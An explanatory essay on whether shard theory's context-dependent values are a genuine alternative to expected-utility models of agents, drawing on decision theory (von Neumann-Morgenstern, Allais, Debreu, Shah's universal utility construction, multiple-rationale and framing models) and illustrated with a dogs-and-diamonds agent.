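# Are context-dependent values a real alternative to utility functions, or a redescription of them?

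## The dispute and the terms it uses

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. Its standard model describes an agent, meaning anything that can deliberate and act, with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers more. The agent picks the option whose outcomes have the highest number on average. Writers on AI safety have often described advanced AI systems this way. In 2022, AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed another description, which they called shard theory. They argued that people have many separate values, each of which influences decisions in some situations but has little or no influence in others. Pope expects AI systems that learn by similar processes to develop values that work in much the same way.

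Critics answer that context-dependent values merely restate what some utility function already contains, an objection known here as the redescription charge. They rely on an observation older than shard theory. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* stated it plainly in 2021: any behaviour, even that of a creature that only twitches, is consistent with maximising expected utility, given some utility function. Defenders of shard theory reply that a function fitted to an agent's behaviour need not describe anything inside the agent. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised the practical question in 2023 when he asked Pope whether superhuman AI would look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or like a mishmash of desires that come and go with the situation.

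### Preferences and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. Theorists disagree about what this amounts to. Economists who hold the "revealed preference" view identify preferences with choices, or with dispositions to choose. On their view an agent can compare any two options, since it always has to choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists think a preference is a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may have no such judgement. It is not obvious, for instance, that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

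If an agent can rank a finite set of options without gaps or cycles, a utility function for that ranking always exists, and any numbers in the right order will do. When the options involve chance, the numbers must also show how far apart the options are. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. That sum is the lottery's expected utility, which is found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that chooses whichever available option has the highest expected utility. The zero point and the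 unit are arbitrary, so utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff represent the same preferences.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over lotteries can be described as maximizing expected utility. Their theorem, in its usual modern form, assumes four things. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or to be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that whenever B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers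 an apple to a banana. Independence requires that person to prefer a coin toss that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a toss of the same coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Such results are called representation theorems, which prove that choices obeying certain rules can be described as maximising some function. Decision theorists often defend the rules with money pumps, which are series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off.

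The conditions exclude some preferences that people have. Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with a pair of choices like these, each settled by drawing one of a hundred tickets. The first is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. The second is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. This violates independence, and no utility function over sums of money fits both choices. But a function with finer outcomes can fit them if it treats "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" as a different and worse outcome than plain "nothing".

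### What counts as an outcome

The theorem doesn't specify what the numbers are assigned to, and a great deal depends on that. They could be assigned to world-states, each the condition of the world at a single moment, or to histories, each the whole sequence of states or observations together with the agent's actions. For example, a man with a thousand dollars in his pocket may have earned the money or stolen it. If the final world-state is the same in both cases, a utility function over final world-states has to assign them the same number, but a utility function over histories can assign them different numbers.

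A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it could meet. In the formal version that Bowling and colleagues use, a policy takes in everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible action. A policy and an environment determine how likely each history is, so preferences over histories yield preferences over policies.

A utility function can represent many more preferences when it is defined over histories. Bowling and colleagues apply the four conditions to histories and then try to break the resulting utility into rewards, one for each step. This is easy if each step's reward is the rise in utility it brings. But such a reward can depend on everything that has happened before, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. To get a reward that depends only on the most recent experience, they have to add a fifth condition,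 on how the agent's preferences between two histories change when the same step comes before both.

Shard theorists reject a model much narrower than anything the theorem establishes. *Is Strong Coherence Anti-Natural*, a forum post that draws on shard theory, calls its target "strong coherence", meaning that a system chooses, at least approximately, whatever maximises the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states. An agent could satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions over histories and still lack strong coherence. Some of the dispute arises because one side defends the broad claim while the other attacks the narrow one.

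### How shard theory describes a value

Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decision-making. They acknowledge that this is broader than ordinary usage, since it includes a liking for doughnuts, which few people would call a value. A "shard" is the set of learned computations that produce such an influence. "Context" means mental context, the signals that reach the relevant circuit in the brain, so a thought of juice can activate a juice shard even when no juice is present.

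The theory rests on three assumptions about the human brain. First, most of the detailed wiring of the cortex starts out random, so genes cannot install a finished value, because the place in the brain where a concept such as juice will end up is not fixed in advance. Second, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and so builds a model of the world. Third, the brain has inborn reward circuits. When one of them fires, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led up to the reward, which makes them likelier in similar situations. Pope and Turner call this strengthening reinforcement.

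Their main example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. The baby happens to sip some, a circuit that detects sugar fires, and she becomes more likely to grab a pouch in plain view. At this stage she has only a reflex to move her arm towards a pouch in the middle of her visual field. Later she has a rough model of the room and knows that there is juice behind her. She happens to turn round, sees the pouch, grabs it and drinks. The reward strengthens turning round as well, but only when she believes the juice is behind her. After many such episodes she has a cluster of habits around juice, each of which draws on her model of the world. Once she can plan, these habits affect which plans she adopts.

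By then other values have formed too, and they may favour different plans. Pope and Turner call what follows "bidding". An active juice shard makes the baby more likely to adopt a plan she expects to end in juice, and less likely to adopt one without it. A value attached to a friendly adult pushes her towards the adult. She must somehow settle on one plan, because if she kept turning back and forth she would get neither. On this account the shard bids for juice and has no particular tendency to bid for reward. So an adult who likes juice would not want a wire in the brain to stimulate the sugar circuit directly, even knowing it would work, because life with the wire would contain less juice.

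A shard is most active in situations like those that formed it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, uses friendship as an example. A friend's smile sets off a reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and the resulting "friendship-shard" inclines the person to spend time with the friend again, mostly when the friend is nearby. Pope and Turner explain in the same way why some shoppers avoid the sweets aisle altogether. Seeing sweets strengthens these shoppers' wish for them, which gives them good reason to stay away. An agent that maximised expected utility over sweets, leisure and health would not need to avoid the aisle, because it would decide whether to buy sweets and walk down whichever aisle it liked.

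Pope and Turner contrast values with utility functions in two ways. They say that values bid for and against options instead of grading them, and that values vary with context while a utility function would stay the same. The first contrast is hard to assess because they give no rule for combining the bids. If the bids for each plan simply add up and the plan with the highest total wins, then the agent is grading plans by a number at that moment. The remaining difference would be that the grades shift as different values become active. In his AXRP interview, Pope described values as having two parts. The first is a bias in which plans come to mind. When asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters, and no one thinks of an explosion that throws her body clear. The second is an ability to compare plans or outcomes and put them in order. This comes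 close to what decision theorists call a preference ordering, so Pope at least does not deny that people rank things. He and the defenders of utility functions disagree about whether a single ranking holds in every situation.

As an account of people, shard theory has support for its emphasis on context, but it also has gaps. *Shard Theory*, a review posted in 2024, compared it with research on learning in psychology and neuroscience. The review found that the theory resembles conditioning, in which an animal or person learns to respond to particular cues, but objected that it leaves out influences from higher-level thinking that may make values less tied to one setting. Pope and Turner present the juice story as speculation, and mention a pigeon experiment whose results seem to contradict their explanation of why people stick with losing projects. The idea that people lack a single scale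 of value does not depend on shard theory. In psychology, Walasek and Brown (2023) proposed that people can compare options only by particular standards, which may reflect their current goals or state, and that no common scale of value underlies these standards.

### An agent with two values

Suppose an agent cares about dogs and diamonds, and divides its day between work and home. In each place it can have one of two things. A photograph at work triggers its care for dogs, and a ring at home triggers its wish for diamonds.

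| Place | Trigger | If it chooses dogs | If it chooses diamonds | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Photograph | 1 unit of dog care | 4 diamonds | Dogs |
| Home | Ring | 4 units of dog care | 1 diamond | Diamonds |

The agent ends the day with 1 unit of dog care and 1 diamond. If it had chosen diamonds at work and dogs at home, it would have had 4 of each. The question of whether this agent has a utility function is three separate questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

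One question is whether anyone can write down a utility function that fits the agent's choices. If outcomes are the day's totals, and more of each good is better, no function fits, because any such function ranks 4 of each good above 1 of each, and the agent ended up with 1 of each when it could have had 4. If outcomes are histories, dog care at work and dog care at home are different outcomes, and a function that rates dogs above diamonds at work and below them at home fits everything the agent does.

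Writing the function down does not necessarily add information. Someone who built it from the table could use it to predict that the agent will do the same tomorrow, but the table alone supports that prediction, and the function does not predict what the agent will do in a third place, such as a garden. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that if goals are defined purely by behaviour, the computation inside the agent can only carry out the policy that defines the goal or re-express it in another form. The same objection applies to a careless use of shard theory. Inferring a "dog value that is active at work" from the agent's choice of dogs at work adds nothing to the observation. Naming the photograph as the trigger is more informative because it implies that the choice may change if someone takes the photograph away.

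The remaining question is whether the agent contains a utility function. On the behavioural reading, an agent has a utility function if its choices fit one. On the mechanistic reading, something inside the agent has to encode the function and drive its choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not establish that anything does. An encyclopedia article also called *Decision Theory* states that rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility, and need not do so explicitly. Two robots could both behave as the table describes. One looks up a score for each option in each place and takes the highest. The other has no scores, only a circuit that responds to photographs of dogs and another that responds to rings. As long as the photograph stays at work and the ring stays at home, nobody could tell the robots apart by their choices.

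## The case that context-dependent values are only a redescription

Critics of shard theory can grant that the two robots differ internally and still hold that they have the same preferences, since one utility function fits the choices of both. How informative this claim is depends on how the critic finds the function. One method works for every agent, so it reveals almost nothing about any of them. Other methods work for fewer agents and are more informative.

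### A utility function for any policy

The method that always works starts from the agent's policy. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, set it out in 2018. Let h be any history of observations and actions up to now, and let a be an action the agent could take next. Then:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

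The agent's total utility is the sum of these scores over all its steps. If there are ten steps, no policy can total more than 10, because no step is worth more than 1. The agent's own policy totals 10, because at every step it picks the action that scores 1, whatever it has observed. A policy that acts differently at some step scores 0 there, so its total is at most 9. If a policy has probability p of acting differently at least once, its expected total is at most 10 − p. The agent's own policy therefore has the highest expected utility, and the only policies that tie with it are those that differ from it only in situations they never reach.

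This proof assumes that the policy always picks one definite action. For an agent that tosses a coin between two actions, the formula can give 1 to both. The agent still maximises U, but so would an agent that took the first action every time.

The proof also assumes that every history lasts equally long. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the first step. Switching off scores 1 and ends the history. A rival policy leaves the robot on and scores 0 at the first step. It then scores 1 at each of the nine remaining steps by doing whatever the original policy prescribes for a robot that is still running. The rival totals 9, so the original policy no longer maximises U. The remedy is to score an action 1 only if it and all earlier actions match the original policy. Staying on then totals 0, which is less than the 1 for switching off.

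The step-by-step scores are optional. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, AI Impacts supposes that the agent's utility function rates the history that actually happened above every other. This doesn't require knowing what the agent would have done in other circumstances, so it takes less information but also describes the agent less fully.

For the agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, the only part of the history that matters is the place. Choosing dogs at work scores 1 and so does choosing diamonds at home. The other two choices score 0. The agent could have four different days:

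| Choice at work | Choice at home | Dog care | Diamonds | Total of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Diamonds | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dogs | Dogs | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Diamonds | Diamonds | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Diamonds | Dogs | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The agent's actual day ranks first, and the day that would have brought it 4 each of dog care and diamonds ranks last. This can happen because the scores depend on the act of choosing, not on how much of either the agent gets.

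The construction is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, even though the theorem excludes some patterns of preference. Shah explains that most of the theorem's conditions concern lotteries, and that someone who knows only which action follows each history never sees the agent compare lotteries. Without probabilities, the conditions require little more than a transitive ranking, which we can get by placing whatever the agent chose above whatever it rejected. The same method gives a utility function to people who choose as Allais described. Taking the certain $2,400 and taking the $2,500 gamble in the other choice each score 1, and the money itself has no effect on the score. This is the most extreme version of the remedy of finer outcomes. Shah was not defending utility functions, and concluded that calling an agent an expected utility maximiser in this sense rules out no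 behaviour.

### Where the argument came from

Shah credits the construction to page 6 of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training AI systems on a learned model of what their users want. Their purpose was narrower than Shah's. They wanted to show that some reward function would produce the behaviour users intend. They take H to be the set of histories in which the agent behaves that way, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. They argue that if H is not empty, an agent that earns the most reward possible will keep to H.

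If we replace H with the set of histories that a given policy could produce, we get Shah's construction. It includes the remedy for histories that end early, because an agent that has departed from the policy can never get back into the set. One of the paper's authors pointed this out in reply to Shah. Leike and colleagues also warned that a reward function can exist without being useful in practice, since a reward model may be unable to represent it or may need too much data to learn it.

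Kaj Sotala had already conceded the general claim in a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, which granted that an "insanely complex utility function" could in principle model a person's preferences. He doubted that it was the most useful model, and offered decision field theory, from psychology, as an alternative. For example, a person might have to choose between two bets on the same event. The first pays 200 if the event happens and loses 200 if it doesn't. The second loses 500 if the event happens and pays 500 if it doesn't. If the probabilities are fixed, standard theory gives the same answer every time. In decision field theory, the person's attention moves back and forth between the two outcomes. Thinking about the event happening adds weight to the first bet, thinking about it not happening adds weight to the second, and the person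 chooses once either bet has gathered enough weight. The same person can therefore choose differently on two occasions, even with the same payoffs and odds.

Sotala built decision field theory up from standard utility theory in seven stages, each of which includes the previous one as a special case. Utility theory is therefore the special case in which attention never shifts. This weakens any argument that utility functions must be more basic because they can represent everything else, since here the model with shifting preferences is the more general one.

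A commenter replied to Sotala that the utility function need not be complex. Given any model that predicts what a person will do, we can add a wrapper that, at each moment, gives 1 to the action the model predicts and 0 to every other action, then selects the action with the highest score. The result is a utility maximiser only slightly more complicated than the original model. The commenter thought this was useful because it lets us compare people and machines in a single form. Eight years later, Shah used nearly the same formula to argue that the form is too general to support conclusions about AI.

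### Preferences that depend on circumstances

Critics also have a better argument, which doesn't need the wrapper. Ordinary preferences depend on circumstances, and decision theory has always allowed for this. Someone who wants hot coffee in cold weather and iced tea in hot weather can still have a utility function, which assigns 3 to the drink that suits the weather and 1 to the drink that doesn't. These numbers stay the same all year, and we can apply them to choices we didn't consider when we assigned them. Suppose she has to order today for tomorrow, when there is a 70% chance of cold weather. Coffee has an expected utility of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, and iced tea has 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, so she should order coffee. If the chance of cold falls below half, she should order tea. According to the critics, a value that is active at work and inactive at home is the same kind of preference.

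Her preferences do lack one property, which decision theorists call separability. *Separability*, a chapter of a decision theory textbook, introduces it with a person choosing a flat by size, location and price. If they prefer the cheaper of two flats that share a certain size and location, they prefer the lower price conditional on that size and location. If they prefer the lower price whatever the size and location, that preference is independent of the other attributes. Preferences are weakly separable when the preference over each single attribute is independent of the others in this way.

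Strong separability applies the test to several attributes at once. When two flats share some attributes, the choice between them must not depend on what those shared attributes are. Suppose someone prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 square metres if both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat if both cost £400. This violates strong separability but not weak separability, which only restricts choices between flats that differ in one attribute.

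Strong separability matters because of a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. Complete and transitive preferences over combinations of at least three attributes can be represented by a sum of separate scores, one for each attribute, if and only if they are strongly separable. The theorem requires a further technical condition when there are too many combinations to list. A sum is much simpler than a general utility function. With ten independent desires, each either satisfied or not, a general function may need a different number for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A sum needs only ten numbers, one for each desire, which is added when that desire is satisfied.

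A sum of fixed scores cannot represent the preferences of the coffee drinker, who prefers coffee on cold days and tea on hot days. If each drink and each kind of weather had its own score, cold weather would add the same amount to both drinks, so coffee would need a higher score than tea. By the same reasoning, her preference on hot days would require tea to have a higher score than coffee, which is a contradiction. A general utility function avoids this by giving a number to each combination of drink and weather. So a shard theorist who shows that the value of dogs varies with the place has refuted a sum of fixed scores, but the critic can still offer a utility function.

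Preferences spread over time can also violate separability. A person who enjoys wine now and then, but not every day, values today's glass according to what they drank yesterday and will drink tomorrow. That preference seems reasonable.

Critics could go further and try to explain away the dependence on context. If an agent has a basic desire for something, we would expect it always to prefer more of that thing when everything else it cares about stays the same. *Separability* suggests that, on this view, a failure of separability may show only that we have not yet found the agent's basic desires. Perhaps the coffee drinker really wants to be comfortable, whatever the weather. This is convincing because we can find out whether she is comfortable without watching what she orders. The explanation is weaker for dogs and diamonds, because the obvious candidate for a basic desire is "getting whatever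 this place reminds me of", and the only evidence for that desire is the choices it would have to explain.

The coffee example doesn't cover every kind of dependence on context. On a hot day in July, the coffee drinker still agrees that coffee will be the better drink in January. But someone might prefer £100 today to £105 tomorrow, and also prefer £105 in eleven days to £100 in ten. If her tastes stay the same, in ten days she will want the £100 and regret having chosen the £105, because she and her later self rank the same two outcomes differently.

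The agent with two values could resemble either person. Suppose we ask it at work, with the photograph in view, what it would like at home that evening. If it answers "diamonds", it resembles the coffee drinker, and a single function over places and goods describes it well. If it answers "dogs" and then takes diamonds when it gets home, its ranking has changed on the way, so no function over places and goods alone can match both the answer and the choice. The critic would have to count the moment of choosing as part of the outcome, which returns us to U(h, a).

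### Three versions aimed at shard theory

One critic wrote that nothing they had read so far seemed to rule out modelling shards as subagents, each with its own utility function that applies in certain contexts. In the example, we could let the dog value count five times as much as the diamond value at work, and the reverse at home. At work, 1 unit of dog care then scores 5 and 4 diamonds score 4, so the agent takes dogs. At home, 4 units of dog care score 4 and 1 diamond scores 5, so it takes diamonds. The rule that produces these scores is itself a utility function, defined over places and goods together. The critic blamed informality, since shard theorists use words such as "motivations" without defining them, which makes it hard to tell what their claims exclude. Pope and Turner also give no rule for combining bids, which makes this even harder.

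A critic who describes shards this way keeps the mathematics of utility but concedes much of what shard theorists were arguing for. At work the agent treats one unit of dog care as worth five diamonds, and at home as worth a fifth of a diamond. Because the exchange rate changes twenty-five-fold between the two places, no fixed function over the day's totals fits the agent's choices. The description also suits some shards better than others. A baby's early reflex to reach for a pouch in plain view doesn't obviously involve ranking outcomes.

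Daniel Filan put a different challenge to Pope on AXRP. Pope had explained that shards can act on a person's own thoughts. For example, a shard might activate when someone is thinking rudely and push their thoughts towards something kinder. Filan replied that simple influences that combine in such complicated ways would presumably learn to preserve resources, and that a person made up of them might become an expected utility maximiser or something very close to one.

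Suppose the agent with two values starts checking, before it chooses, whether a different pair of choices would bring it more of both goods. It now takes diamonds at work and dogs at home, and finishes the day with 4 of each. The photograph still activates its care for dogs and the ring still activates its wish for diamonds, but the agent no longer misses a chance to get more of both. Its choices fit a utility function over the day's totals. So we can't infer that an agent fails to maximise expected utility from the fact that many contextual influences shape its decisions. Shard theorists would also have to answer the arguments that competent agents tend towards coherence, and if they could, they would not need shards to argue that such agents don't maximise expected utility.

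Pope told Filan that he used to hold a similar view, expecting shards to make every trade that benefited them and sign every worthwhile insurance contract. He came to think that this would take far too much computation. The agent would have to predict all the contexts it will meet and work out how much weight each shard should have, and the number of possibilities to search is probably exponential. If it predicted its contexts wrongly, it would also get the weights wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that agents become perfectly coherent, but a weaker reason to doubt that they come close, since the agent in the example had to notice only one swap.

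In *ricraz's shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that shard theorists are so determined to rebut the idea of a rational maximiser that they neglect how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. His example is ordinary concern for other people's welfare, which can grow into a consistent concern for producing the best consequences overall. Ngo and Filan are making a claim about what learning and reflection do to an agent, so evidence could count against it, which isn't true of U(h, a).

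The third version comes from within shard theory itself. David Udell published an overview in 2022, also called *Shard Theory*, with feedback from Pope and Turner. He treats a person's utility function as an ordering over possible worlds that meets some consistency conditions, and observes that it is far too big for a brain to represent. A brain can hold a compressed version that loses some of the detail and consists of a few shards, each representing one term in the utility function. The terms concern things such as lollipops or human flourishing, which the brain learns to pick out from sensory input. On this account, shards are the form that a utility function takes in a limited mind, so the two don't compete.

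A brain might compress its preferences in this way because it would need only ten numbers instead of 1,024. Debreu's theorem shows that a simple sum of the terms can represent strongly separable preferences exactly, but context-dependent preferences are generally not separable. Simply adding the terms would therefore lose the feature that shard theory was meant to describe. Udell could let the weight of each term vary with the context, as in the example with the five-fold weights, but the brain would then have to store or compute the weights as well, which would reduce the compression.

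In Pope and Turner's juice story, the baby never starts with a ranking of possible worlds that she could compress into her later values. A full utility function might still be a useful idealisation of those values, but the story doesn't require one to have existed.

### What the charge needs

The redescription charge goes beyond the universal construction only if it uses a utility function that the agent could fail to maximise. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper on the design of AI programs, describes such a function. The designer defines the task by choosing a utility function over whole histories of the world's states. A program's value is the utility of the history it brings about, averaged over the environments it might face. The program need not contain any representation of the function, but it can still do badly because the designer chose the function independently of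 what the program does. No agent can do badly by U(h, a), because its own policy determines which actions score 1.

Unlike the designer, critics of shard theory have to infer the utility function from the agent's choices. They can still decide what counts as an outcome before looking at the choices they want to explain, and then keep each outcome's utility fixed when the context changes. Some defenders of utility functions also ask for the simplest function that matches the agent's preferences. Pope doubts that simplicity is enough, because one can rewrite a neural network as the minimiser of an "energy function" that is no more informative about its preferences than the network's weights.

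A critic could vary the amounts offered to the dog-and-diamond agent at work and at home, and use its choices to estimate how much it values each good in each place. The critic could then ask it in the morning, before it has seen the photograph or the ring, to choose for the whole day. If the estimates predict that choice, and still predict its choices after someone moves the photograph to the house, a single utility function accounts for the behavior that shard theorists attribute to two values. If the critic has to add new numbers for each new place and each new position of the photograph, the utility function only records which value determined the choice in each situation.

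## When either description says something testable

Shah accepted that some utility function fits every agent, and asked what anyone learns from that. His example is a robot that twitches because its motors follow a random number generator. Nothing inside it calculates a utility, and it doesn't gather resources to twitch for longer. But if we score each twitch 1 when it happens, the robot is a perfect maximiser. If it breaks down, we can just add that breaking down at that moment also scored 1. Nothing the robot does could count against this description, so it doesn't help us predict the robot's next movement. A function that fits the robot's whole policy, not just one run, is even less informative, because it scores every movement the same and so fits every other agent too.

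In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez argued that every object in the universe can be modelled as an expected utility maximiser, and agreed with Shah that this doesn't make an object's behaviour goal-directed. But he argued that when it is a good idea to model something this way, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person modelling it. On this view we should ask when a utility function is worth using, since one always exists.

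### How much a single ranking excludes

Once we fix the outcomes, a utility function can be very informative. Shah describes it as a compact way to write down choices. Ten outcomes make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so a full record of someone's choices between them has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, one ranking of the ten outcomes replaces all 45. Ignoring ties, there are 2⁴⁵ possible records, about 35 trillion, and only 10! = 3,628,800 rankings. About one possible record in ten million fits a ranking, so anyone who predicts that an agent's record will fit one runs a real risk of being wrong.

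A utility function is easier to refute when the choices include lotteries. There are infinitely many lotteries over ten outcomes, and ten numbers determine the choice between any two of them. The traveller's utilities of 1 for Cardiff, 3/4 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam therefore also apply to choices the traveller has not yet made. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375. A 40% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.4, so we should expect the traveller to choose it. If the traveller chooses the coin toss, no utility function over the three cities fits both that choice and the earlier one used to set the utilities.

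Allais found people whose choices failed a test of this kind, and the remedy was to treat "nothing" as two different outcomes. If we can always split outcomes this way after seeing the choices, no choices can fail the test.

### Dividing outcomes more finely

Suppose someone picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No ranking of the three fruits fits these choices. A defender of utility functions can reply that getting an apple when the alternative was a banana is a different outcome from getting an apple when the alternative was a cherry. This gives six outcomes, two for each choice. None of them appears in more than one choice, so a ranking can put the chosen outcome of each pair above the rejected one.

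The philosopher James Dreier, in *Rational preference* (1996), calls this fine individuation and warns that it could make the axioms of decision theory trivial. Nobody could reveal intransitive preferences by their behaviour, because the banana someone turns down on Monday and the banana they accept on Tuesday are different alternatives. A full ranking of the six outcomes would also have to compare "an apple instead of a banana" with "a banana instead of a cherry". Nobody could act on such a preference, because we can't offer anyone that choice without changing what the alternatives are.

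Dreier also thinks the advice to maximise expected utility is misleading. People who obey the axioms maximise it already, and people who break them have no utility function to maximise. Any constraint on choice therefore has to come from the axioms, and they rule nothing out if outcomes are described finely enough. Sugden (1991) made a related point in reply to economists who equate rationality with consistency. He argued that choices are consistent with one another only relative to some theory.

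Dreier proposes asking people whether they meant to draw the distinction. If the person choosing fruit says that an apple is the same option whatever lies next to it, their preferences really do conflict. Asking is less useful for a baby, who can't answer, or for an AI system whose answers may not reflect what drives its choices.

John Broome had proposed a stricter limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He argued that rationality allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. A polite guest, for example, might take a slice of cake when it is the second largest on the plate but leave it when it is the largest. Taking the largest slice would look greedy, which is a reason to care about the difference, so under Broome's rule we can count taking that slice as a different outcome in each case. The person choosing fruit seems to have no comparable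 reason to care whether an apple was next to a banana or a cherry. If so, we can count only three outcomes, one for each fruit, and the choices are irrational.

Broome was arguing against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. He argued that coherence requires nothing if we may divide outcomes as we like, and that restricting how we divide them places rational limits on preferences that moderate Humeans reject. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that standard decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the agent, so it cannot tell us whether that description is legitimate. The paper concludes that moderate Humeanism survives, but that Broome has shown the need for a theory of how to describe decisions.

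Broome's rule doesn't help us predict what an agent will do. Suppose an agent chooses dogs only when it can see a photograph of one, and has no good reason to care about the photograph. Broome's rule stops us from including the photograph in the outcome, so we have to call the agent irrational. But the photograph still affects its choices, so we need to include it somewhere to predict them. We need to know which differences the agent responds to, and we need evidence for this besides the choices we are trying to explain.

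### The same problem for context-dependent values

Shard theorists face a version of this problem too. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) considered someone who has several rankings and uses one of them for each set of options on offer. They proved that if there are n options, n − 1 rankings are enough to fit any choices.

The person choosing fruit needs two. Suppose that, when all three fruits are on offer, this person takes the apple:

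| Fruit on offer | Choice | Ranking in use |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, banana | Apple | Apple, cherry, banana |
| Banana, cherry | Banana | Banana, cherry, apple |
| Cherry, apple | Cherry | Banana, cherry, apple |
| All three | Apple | Apple, cherry, banana |

The same recipe works for any number of options. It starts with an option the person does not take from the full menu, such as the cherry. Each of the other options gets a ranking that puts it first and the cherry second. If the person takes something other than the cherry, the ranking that starts with that option explains the choice. If the person takes the cherry, some option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking that starts with the missing option puts the cherry above everything else on offer.

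With three options, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice, counting one choice from each pair and one from all three. A single ranking can produce only six of them, but two rankings can produce all 24 if which one applies depends on the options offered. A careless shard theorist could call the two rankings an apple value and a banana value, and say that the apple value is active whenever apples and bananas are both on offer. This would be no more informative than the utility function of the twitching robot. Pope and Turner let several values influence one choice, but their theory still allows at least as many patterns, because one value can also decide alone.

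The theorem still lets us distinguish better explanations from worse ones. Kalai and colleagues propose looking for the smallest number of rankings that fits a person's choices, and treat an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it needs. They prove that as the number of options, n, grows, the share of choice patterns that need fewer than n − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. So if two rankings fit someone's choices among many options, the fit is unlikely to be an accident. Their first example is a diner who orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but orders steak when the menu also has frog's legs. Two rankings are enough however long the menu is, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner's ranking may change because frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen.

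Counting rankings can greatly overstate how complex a rule is. Suppose a voter always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale when an odd number are standing. This rule takes one line to state, but with 10,000 possible candidates it needs more than 9,400 rankings. Kalai and colleagues suggest a better explanation, in which the voter has two opposed aims and tries to balance them in every choice. This is close to what Pope and Turner mean by bidding. A shard theorist's description of an agent with only two values could therefore be correct and still fail this test. Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude for a different reason, which is that it ignores how easy it is to say when each ranking applies. That ease is part of what makes the explanation of the diner appealing.

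### Fixing the contexts in advance

A shard theorist can avoid the problem by saying in advance what counts as a context. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) developed a theory of this kind in *(A, f)*. They describe each choice by the options on offer and a "frame", observable information that should not affect a rational assessment of the options but does affect the choice. The order of names on a ballot paper is one example. In one class of models, each frame triggers a ranking of the options, and the person chooses the highest-ranked one available.

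If nobody can observe the frames, the theory rules out nothing, because we can suppose a hidden frame for each option that someone sometimes takes from a menu. Salant and Rubinstein give an example in which the frame is a person's mood. The person has one ranking, and takes the top option when in a good mood and the bottom option when in a bad mood. Suppose the ranking is apple, banana, cherry. An observer who ignores moods sees the person take apples and cherries from the full menu, but never bananas. When offered only two fruits, though, the person sometimes takes a banana over an apple and sometimes takes a banana over a cherry. No fixed preference between the fruits fits all these choices, since another fruit would have to rank above the banana for it never to be chosen from the full menu. An observer who can see the person's mood can predict every choice.

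A theory in which each frame triggers one ranking can also be false. Suppose another person considers only the first two options they notice. They notice apples first, then bananas, then cherries, but they like cherries best and apples least. From the full menu they take the banana, because they never consider the cherry. If we remove the apple, they consider the other two and take the cherry. The frame is the same in both cases, since they consider two options each time. But no single ranking picks the banana from all three fruits and the cherry from the last two, so the theory is false of this person.

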